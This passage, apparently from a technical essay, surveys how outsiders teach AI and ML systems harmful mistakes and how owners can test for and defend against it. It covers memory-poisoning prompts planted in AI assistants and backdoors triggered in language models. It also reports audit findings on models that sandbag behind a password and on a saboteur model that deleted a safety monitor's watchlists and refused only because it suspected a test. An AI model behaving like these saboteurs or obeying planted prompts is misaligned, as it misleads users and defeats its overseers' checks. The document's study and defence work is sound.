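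Data on how often sellers do this are hard to find, so the size of the problem is unknown. The evidence of attacks on other people's ratings is clearer. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of abuse that Google has faced, describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in the app stores. They wanted to do damage at once, so they did not need to build trust first.

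### A trading program with a fixed rule

Two Norwegian day traders independently discovered that they could move the prices set by a trading program belonging to the brokerage Timber Hill by buying a few shares at a time. All day the program offered to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and it earned the difference. It changed both prices after each trade, however small the trade was.

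The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how the traders exploited this. They bought a large block of shares from the program, pushed its prices up with a series of small purchases and sold everything back to it. Sometimes they did the reverse, selling first and pushing the prices down.

For a simple example, suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and every trade moves both prices by 1 krone.

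| The trader's action | Price per share | Program's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| buys 1,000 shares | 100 | 100 and 101 |
| buys 10 shares, four times | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 104 and 105 |
| sells 1,000 shares | 104 | 103 and 104 |
| sells the other 40 shares | 103 | 102 and 103 |

The trader pays 104,100 kroner and receives 108,120, a profit of 4,020. The small purchases total only 40 shares, but they raise the price at which the trader can sell all 1,040. If the program had instead moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, by 1 krone per 1,000, the trader would have lost about 39 kroner on the same trades.

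The real gains were of a similar size. One trader made 243,000 kroner before commission from the 42 instances prosecutors charged, or about 5,800 kroner per instance. The other made 156,442 kroner from 30 instances, or about 5,200 each. They sometimes lost money. The method worked because few other people traded these shares, and the traders had to finish within minutes, before someone else changed the prices.

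The Oslo stock exchange noticed the trading when its surveillance system raised automatic alarms. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the case, explains that the prices of three shares were swinging unusually widely within single days. The same three member firms were involved every time and usually accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the volume. The exchange examined well over 100 cases. On 14 March 2008 the swings in one share became so large that the exchange halted trading.

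A district court convicted the traders in 2010 and gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two. Knudsen (2012), who prosecuted the case, points out in *Robotsaken* that all five judges thought the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The majority applied an unwritten exception for conduct that the law was not meant to punish. In its summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) explains that the practice seemed generally accepted in the market and that the traders had acted openly in response to an inefficiency.

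The leading opinion also pointed out that a company may reasonably accept such a weakness as a cost of automation, because a better program might cost more than the losses. The main dissent replied that a human trader would soon have seen that this way of trading kept losing money and would have stopped. The program could not correct itself, so the two traders continued for months.

It is debatable whether the program was learning at all. Its rule was faulty from the start, so the traders didn't teach it a bad habit. Instead, they learned how it behaved. Information Age quotes one of them telling a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." But Kloft and Laskov's detector also has a fixed rule and changes only a stored average, much as this program changed only its prices. Any definition of learning that includes the detector also includes the program, though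 the program learned poorly because it adjusted to trades but not to its own losses.

The case clearly meets the conditions of access, cheap teaching and the ability to act at the right moment. The lesson had to last only a few minutes, so the case is weak evidence about persistence. It is also unclear which tests Timber Hill ran, although the company eventually stopped moving its prices in this way. The traders raised the stakes themselves by buying the large block first, rather than waiting for the stakes to rise.

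### False reports to Gmail

Gmail learns partly from its users' clicks. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Google uses automatic classification and the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to count how much spam and legitimate mail comes from each source, such as an internet address or domain. These counts determine the source's reputation, which can change very quickly. Gmail immediately labels mail from sources with very low reputations as spam.

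An adversary can submit a much larger share of these reports than it receives of the mail. Taylor and colleagues note that many users rarely check their spam folders, so honest "Not Spam" clicks are rare. Suppose a campaign lands in a million spam folders and 100 real users mark it "Not Spam". If the spammer also sends it to 1,000 accounts of its own and marks it "Not Spam" in each, those accounts supply 91 percent of the "Not Spam" reports but receive only 0.1 percent of the messages. Spammers can create thousands of accounts with programs, and they pay people to solve the puzzles meant to block those programs or trick people into solving them.

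Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any succeeded or what the spammers gained. Gmail combines several classifiers with its reputation system, so misleading one part may not have been enough to get spam through.

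The attempts are good evidence that outsiders can reach the data the system learns from and think the effort worthwhile. They don't show that what the system learned lasted, got past Google's tests or helped a later attack. Taylor and colleagues observe that unwanted advertisements are only annoying, while phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or bank details, can have severe consequences. Spammers could therefore improve a sender's reputation with harmless mail and then use it for phishing, but neither account describes such a case.

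### Recommendations planted in assistants

Within a day of its release in 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was repeating abuse that users had taught it, whereas a false memory in a modern assistant can go unnoticed until the user asks about the subject it concerns. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents companies that try to plant such memories to promote themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

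The prompts are attached to buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or to ordinary sharing links. A click opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source or the best place for financial news. Some prompts contain whole advertisements, with lists of product features.

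In the laboratory attacks on memory, the false information usually came from a document or an email. Here it arrives as the user's own message, so a screen that treats the user's instructions as trusted, like the one Torres and colleagues tested, would probably let it through.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners easily add such a button. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Every company in the sample was a real business, and one sold security products. Most may not have seen themselves as attackers, since websites have long used similar tricks to rise in search results.

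The effect of these attempts is unknown. Microsoft demonstrated with an invented website that a click could add an entry to an assistant's memory, but it counted only attempts, and did not measure how many memories assistants stored or how many purchases followed. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its most striking example, in which a finance chief commits millions of dollars to a cloud provider because of a forgotten click, is hypothetical.

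The prompts meet the conditions that a company can access the system and teach it with little effort, at least for some assistants. The company doesn't need to be present later, because the user's own question triggers the recommendation. The same memory could influence the choice of a recipe or a long contract, so the stakes depend on what the user asks. Microsoft's report doesn't measure how long the memories last or whether ordinary tests would reveal them.

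A planted memory may also help people other than the company that planted it. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comment sections and forums. If an assistant has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative, it may give too much weight to what a stranger posts there.

### Attacks missing from the record

These cases are a poor sample of all attacks, because an attack that succeeds and stays hidden never enters the record. Sometimes even the victim doesn't know an attack took place. The Federal Reserve notes that lenders often don't investigate why an account defaulted, so they may write off a bust-out as an ordinary bad debt. A company that chose the wrong supplier on its assistant's advice would probably blame its own judgement.

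Adversaries who repeat an attack are more likely to be found out. Suppose each instance has an independent 2 percent chance of making someone suspicious. An adversary who strikes 72 times, the number of instances in the Norwegian charges, then has a 77 percent chance of being discovered. The New Jersey ring used thousands of identities, and the spammers sent reports in bulk. Someone who prepares for months and strikes once would leave a single bad decision that looks much like an ordinary error. The lack of such cases in the record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

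The search method also affects which cases people find. Microsoft's published search queries match links whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". They would miss a prompt that planted a preference in other words, or a document that planted a false memory.

Failed attacks are missing too, in their case because companies seldom publish them. Bursztein advises defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and a company that follows this advice has good reason not to reveal which attempts failed. As a result, readers can't calculate a success rate from the record. For Gmail and the assistants there are counts of attempts but not of successes, while for credit fraud there are estimates of successful thefts but no count of the invented borrowers whom lenders turned away for good.

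## What tests can reveal before the stakes are high

An owner can't learn from past incidents how often such attacks succeed, but can test a system before trusting it with an important decision. The simplest way is to try many ordinary inputs and look for mistakes. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of the test inputs, n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^n

If each test has a small probability q of containing the trigger, it takes about 3/q tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. When q is one in a million, that is about three million tests. Three million clean results show only that the trigger is probably rarer than one in a million, so a system that handles 100 million requests a year could still encounter it up to 100 times.

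The system may also behave well on most inputs that contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agent probably ran the harmful command on only about 8 percent of individual attempts. At that rate, testers would need 37 million tests instead of three million.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trigger turns up in testing at all. An adversary can choose one that never does, which makes q zero. Trying possible triggers doesn't help much either. Language models read text as tokens from a vocabulary of, say, 50,000, which gives 125 trillion three-token sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take four years, and trying all five-token sequences would take about ten billion years.

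Many backdoors are triggered by something other than a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists dates, the name of a connected tool and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't guarantee how it will behave inside other software. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents misbehaved only when the system date was in 2026, so tests in 2025 would have missed the backdoor unless the testers had moved the clock forward.

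Sampling is much better at finding a weakness that has no trigger. If an operator simulates 50 floods along the targeted route, a clean copy of Rubinstein and colleagues' network monitor will miss about 2 on average, and a copy poisoned with 10 percent extra traffic for a week will miss about 14. Covering all 144 routes would take 7,200 simulated floods.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

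Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test of inputs and outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company returns an accurate program that secretly checks for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can then sell customers a service that changes minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the program approves the loan.

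Without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature to trigger the check, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. No efficient test can therefore find even one application on which the program differs from an honest program. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one.

Someone who reads the program's parameters might notice the check, but for two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from such a reader by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to some deep networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor.

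In all these constructions, the attacker either writes the check into the model or picks the random numbers, and an outsider who only supplies inputs can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a stronger result: if an adversary can teach a model to recognise a trigger by poisoning only the labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too. Training on the poisoned labels turns a set of labelled examples into a rule for recognising the trigger, and the defender can run the same training to get an equally good rule.

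Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples each, the adversary's models recognised the trigger with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither side's models did better than guessing.

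The proof doesn't cover adversaries who craft training inputs to suit a secret trigger. It also assumes the defender has a set of triggered inputs, which an owner seldom has before an attack. An owner who kept the training data has the adversary's examples, but they are mixed in with the rest of the data.

### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender who checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

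1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, which must answer differently on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

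The defender can look inside the function. One good strategy is to collect the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learn a new function from them, and compare the two functions' answers on the input that has just arrived. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

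How well this works depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the permitted kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The lowest achievable chance of failure is proportional to d × ε, up to one half. If ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The strategy then fails at most about 1.5 percent of the time when d is 1,000, but has no guarantee when d is a million.

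A rare trigger is hard to find by sampling but easier to detect when it arrives, because a function that makes an exception for very few inputs is strange. Christiano and colleagues show this most clearly for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Singling out a rare trigger takes many questions, so the defender can flag any input that follows an unusually long path.

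A defender who checks only important decisions can also tolerate a higher false alarm rate. At a rate of 1 percent, a bank would get about one false alarm per day from checking its 100 largest daily payments, but about 10,000 from checking a million.

The guarantee doesn't extend to most real attacks. Real attackers choose the trigger, but the attacker in the game can't, and Christiano and colleagues explain that defence would be impossible otherwise. Language models also have such a large VC dimension that the bound is of little use, and an attacker who can write any function may scramble it so that no efficient defender notices the change. Kaneko argues that scrambling isn't a problem with poisoned labels, because the attacker never chooses the function directly.

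### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Researchers have had more success with short fixed phrases, because models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) give a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, and often recover pieces of the poisoned training data. They then search the output for recurring fragments.

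A fragment is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, or if it makes the model's answers less varied or sharply different from usual. The method tries the ten most suspicious fragments on ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

The method found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hateful sentence, and in 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about 21 percent. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

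The method requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. Its last step depends on recognising bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a special scanner for the insecure code. They planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, and a model may not memorise 250 documents from a huge pretraining set as well as it memorises fine-tuning data. The method also isn't designed for triggers that depend on context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly notes that filters can't simply block a meaningful trigger, such as a mention of the year.

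Other tests find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so they give an investigator a lead but not proof.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a test that separated working backdoors from clean models and from failed attacks. The misbehaviour rate on the most effective test phrase was 2 percent for a clean model, 53 percent after 20 poisoned examples and 100 percent after 25. But the test phrases included the real trigger, so this is evidence only that the test can recognise a backdoor when its trigger is among the phrases tried.

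### Looking inside the system

An owner who still has a trusted older copy of the model can look for a trigger by examining what training changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Ordinary training also produces large values for many tokens, so Khilar compares each value with those from a few clean versions of the same model.

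In one example, the model agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test flagged none of 6 clean models, but that small a sample is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 39 percent.

An attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely by training the model to keep the measured value low, without weakening the backdoor. But this attacker controlled the training process. Someone who only supplies data can't add a new training goal, so the method may work better against outsiders. Khilar's models had well under a billion parameters, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that such analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

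Other researchers read a model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024. They averaged a model's internal activity over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and used the difference between the averages as a direction. The further a new input's activity lies along that direction, the more likely the model is about to misbehave. The prompts used to build the probe didn't have to include the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), the probe's AUROC was above 99 percent.

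But the probe can only react once the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring than for testing in advance. It may also miss a taught mistake that involves no deception, such as a spam filter trusting the wrong sender or an assistant using a false address from its memory. Probes for poisoned documents, like those Pulipaka and colleagues trained, detect a different signal and could help before the assistant stores anything.

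### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early blind audit with four teams. The model had learned to exploit supposed errors in the reward model used to train it, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams worked out the cause, helped by a small part of the training data that described these errors. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. All the teams knew something was wrong with the model, so the audit couldn't measure false alarms.

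A later audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include normal models. A team had to find which of five models deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Two did, and the other three were normal apart from distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had identified only one of the two underperforming models and had wrongly flagged all three normal ones.

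The auditors could then train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the guilty models' full abilities but sometimes improved innocent ones too, so it was better for removing the behaviour than for proving that it existed. Probes correctly identified one guilty model but also reacted to the distracting habits.

Automated auditors find some behaviours and miss many. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the investigator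 would report one in a model that had none.

The case that was hardest to detect was also the most like an outsider's backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition and almost never in others. Without the politician's name, auditors using fixed prompts never detected it, even when they knew what triggered it. With the name, the best prompts exposed it at most 17 percent of the time.

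Knowing both the name and the condition could also mislead auditors. When an automated auditor had this information, the smallest trained model appeared loyal in 40 percent of conversations, but the untrained version of that model appeared loyal in 70 percent. Without such a comparison, the auditor might have wrongly concluded that an untrained model had been trained to be loyal.

These results suggest that owners should start by asking who would gain from a mistake, and test decisions that involve those people. They should also check the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate training conversations for concern, and it found poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though its precision dropped as that share fell. But their poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, and junk traffic or a polite note about a new email address would be much harder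 to recognise.

### Staging an emergency

If a system might fail only when the stakes are high, testers can simulate high stakes. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* on three versions of Claude that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and on two harmless versions. In one scenario, the model had to urgently repair a safety monitor that had crashed for the third time that week. As its repair, one saboteur deleted the lists of suspicious behaviour that the monitor was supposed to look for.

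A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found damning examples for the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations obscured them. A test can therefore provoke bad behaviour but fail to expose it if the report describes only average behaviour.

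Staged emergencies aren't always better than ordinary questions. One tool in *AuditBench* gave the investigator conversations from mostly high-stakes scenarios, many of which offered a chance for sabotage. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Most of the planted behaviours were unrelated to high stakes, so this isn't a fair test of whether staging would reveal a weakness that is related to them. None of these studies planted a mistake that appears only when the stakes are high and then used staged scenarios to look for it.

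A model may also recognise that a scenario is staged. In another of Treutlein and colleagues' scenarios, an employee invoked emergency authority and gave the saboteur five minutes to release another model without permission. The saboteur's written reasoning included the question "Is this real or a test?" and the point that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, so a tester who looked only at its actions would have recorded a pass. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to behave well when they suspected a test, and the researchers call this an important gap.

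Simpler systems, such as spam filters and traffic monitors, can't reason about whether they are being tested. But a staged test can still miss the vulnerability if it leaves out the detail the adversary has prepared, such as a particular sender or route.

### Comparing versions and replaying history

Another proposal is to give the updated system and an older copy the same high-stakes cases and have a person examine every disagreement. The cases could be past decisions or invented ones. Suppose a taught mistake changes 1 percent of important decisions. A set of 300 cases then has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that reveals the change. If honest learning changes another 3 percent, a reviewer has a manageable load of about 12 disagreements to examine.

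The choice of test cases matters more than their number. On ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger's models behaved almost identically to the originals, so a comparison on routine cases would have found almost nothing. If a system gives scores, testers should compare those as well as its final answers, because the attack that Margiotta and colleagues analysed weakened the scores before it caused any errors.

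The older copy also has to be old enough to reveal gradual change. If the amount of junk that a monitor tolerates grows by 2 percent a week, each version looks much like the last, but the amount rises by 180 percent in a year. A copy from before the teaching began would show the full change, but the reviewer would also have to set aside a year of legitimate changes.

Replay tests what the system would have learned without certain inputs. The owner removes the suspect inputs from the stored history, trains the system again from an earlier point, and compares its decisions with those of the current version. Removing any data can change some decisions, so the owner should also repeat the test, removing random sets of the same size instead, to see how much change is normal.

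Testing an assistant with a memory may require only one extra run. Before the assistant sends a contract, it can prepare the email again without any notes that came from outsiders. If the second email has a different recipient, that is a reason to check. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a simpler detector that looked only at the order of the assistant's operations. In harmless sessions, it raised an alarm whenever the assistant consulted its memory before sending an email. It could not distinguish honest emails from misdirected ones because they differ only in the address, which it ignored.

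Replay requires the owner to have kept the data and to guess which inputs to remove. If an adversary used a thousand accounts, removing one of them changes almost nothing. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model is far too expensive for a routine check, although repeating a short round of fine-tuning may not be. Replay also can't recover data that the system never collected. A website that stopped recommending a restaurant because of fake reviews has no record of what later customers would have thought of it.

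None of the studies above measured how well replay, or comparing decisions on high-stakes cases, exposes a mistake that an outsider has taught the system. The table separates these two proposals from tests with experimental support.

| Taught weakness | Test that could reveal it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Simulated attacks on each likely target; comparison with a copy from before the teaching | Good for simulated floods, which exposed the poisoned network monitor in Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments. Comparison with an old copy is only a proposal. |
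| Trigger | Reconstruction from the model; analysis of changed parameters; staged scenarios | Good for short fixed phrases in fine-tuned models (Bullwinkel and colleagues), and promising for parameters in small models (Khilar). Weak for triggers that depend on context, and untested for high stakes. |
| General fragility | Slightly disturbed inputs, with a clean system for comparison | Moderate. Random noise exposed the poisoned image networks in He and colleagues' experiments, but only on one set of images. |
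| False memory | Probes on incoming documents; a second run without outsiders' notes; a check against an independent source | Good for probes in the laboratory (Pulipaka and colleagues), with doubts about false alarms. The second run and the independent check are only proposals. |

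## Safeguards that limit what inputs can teach

A system may have been taught a mistake even if its owner's tests find nothing. Some safeguards limit the harm planted data can do even if nobody finds the data. Examples include ANTIDOTE, learning algorithms with low swap regret, and screens on an assistant's memory. Owners can also filter training data, divide it among many models, repair a model afterwards, or restrict which decisions newly learned behaviour can affect.

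### Filtering the training data

A common defence is to discard unusual examples before training. The owner scores each example, for instance by its distance from the average of its class, and removes the highest-scoring few percent. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, which defeated every existing attack in their study.

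The outlier filters failed against attacks designed to get past them. With 3 percent planted data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3 to 24 percent, and the error rate of a program that judges film reviews rose from 12 to 29 percent. An outlier filter learns what is normal from data that already includes the planted examples, so an adversary can coordinate those examples to make each one look ordinary.

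These were linear models, and the adversary knew both the clean training data and the test data. Lu (2025) finds in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* that neural networks are much more robust to attacks on overall accuracy, so the 2018 error rates probably overstate the danger of such attacks for neural networks. But an adversary preparing for one decision doesn't need to lower overall accuracy.

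Recent filters for language models have also done badly against subtle poison. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), 1 percent of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Discarding the half of the data that was hardest for the model to fit removed 48 percent of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have removed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on planted examples that looked like ordinary, relevant training data. Most versions of these filters found none of the planted examples.

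*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. But most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. The effect depended on the poisoned share, so an outsider who controls only a small share of the data would probably achieve much less. Filters stopped the standard attacks in the paper's tests, so filtering is still worthwhile against careless adversaries.

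Filtering can also remove the examples an owner most needs, because important cases are often unusual. Suppose a bank trains a system on 100,000 payments, of which 100 are very large. A filter that discards the most unusual 2 percent removes 2,000 payments. These may include all 100 large ones, which would leave the system with no examples of the payments where the stakes are highest.

### Dividing the data among many models

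*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence that doesn't require identifying planted data. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part based only on the item's content, so adding one item can't move any others.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to reject a payment. Each planted item reaches only one model and at worst reverses that model's vote. If 19 votes change, the result is 51 to 49 and the bank still rejects the payment. A twentieth change would produce a tie. In general, the answer stays the same if the number of items an adversary adds or removes is less than

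(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Altering an item counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models. The same vote therefore withstands only 9 altered items.

The owner can use this guarantee without having clean data. If the vote is 70 to 30, removing any 19 of the training items would not have changed the answer. The owner can calculate this number for each decision and hold back an important one if the vote is close. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

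The protection lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The third column gives the number of training images an adversary could add or remove without changing the system's correct answer for at least half the test images.

| Images | Parts | Added or removed images withstood | Accuracy |
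|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 448 | 96% |
| Digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 509 | 93% |
| Photographs (50,000) | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| Photographs (50,000) | 250 | 5 | 56% |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 20 | 89% |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 4 | 56% |

The guarantee is substantial for digits but weak for photographs. Nine images are 0.018 percent of the training set. The ordinary networks that He and colleagues trained on the same photographs reached 81 to 89 percent accuracy. Using more parts can reduce the protection. With 250 parts, the average model got only 35 percent of the photographs right, so the winning answer had a smaller lead.

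Much less accuracy is lost if outsiders can change only the labels. The owner then divides only the labels, and every model can learn from all the images. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi got 89 percent accuracy on the photographs, and at least half the test images were still classified correctly with 392 labels changed.

Later methods give stronger guarantees or lose less accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item to train several models, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) needs fewer parts because it examines how changed labels affect each model. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), dividing the labels of a network of linked items into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20 percent,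 but a new method generally restored it to 70 to 80 percent.

Voting schemes may have little room to improve. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting over divided data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as much as possible from few examples. Larger gains would then have to come from models that need less data.

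Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to a language model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The models together chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel could remove the delay.

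This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, could affect every vote.

Voting can help even where the guarantee no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on human preferences after poisoning 10 percent of the comparisons, enough to reach all 20 parts. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time against a single model and 5.7 percent against the 20 models voting together. They tested one known attack, so a better one might do more damage.

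### Dividing the data by time

A guarantee that counts planted items is of little use if the adversary can add as many as it likes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users but can't directly set the date on which the owner receives an item. They therefore train each model on data from a limited period and let the most recent models vote. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most

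τ + n − 1

models, where n is the number of periods of data that each model uses. The number of planted items doesn't matter.

Suppose an owner trains one model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 vote. A vote of 20 to 4 withstands any attack that lasted up to seven months, because the result would still be at least 13 to 11, but an eighth month could produce a tie. The guarantee therefore protects well against a sudden flood of planted data but offers little protection against an adversary who teaches slowly for a year.

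Such a system is also slow to adapt to genuine change. If fraudsters adopt a new method, only models trained after the change will detect it, and 13 months may pass before those models form a majority of the 24. Using fewer models would reduce this delay, but a shorter attack could then corrupt a majority of them.

### Repairing a model afterwards

An owner who discovers planted data can delete it and retrain from scratch, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular examples with less. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and a language model with 355 million parameters in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave the methods every planted example and up to 10 percent of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining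 across all the attacks.

In one test, 1,250 planted images reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 89 to 70 percent, and further training on clean images raised it to 87 percent. But the same method usually failed to remove mistakes that an adversary had planted for particular inputs, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked in simple linear models: planted examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data hardly corrects. The results apply only to these eight methods within that computing budget, so they don't prove that unlearning is impossible. *MUBox* (2025) also finds that success varies greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

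Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch fails if the owner has found only some of the planted data, because the rest can teach the new model the same trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so an owner who found 750 of 1,000 planted documents might still leave enough. Schoepf and Foster developed an unlearning method for owners who know only some of the planted data. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for an earlier method.

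### Removing a backdoor without finding it

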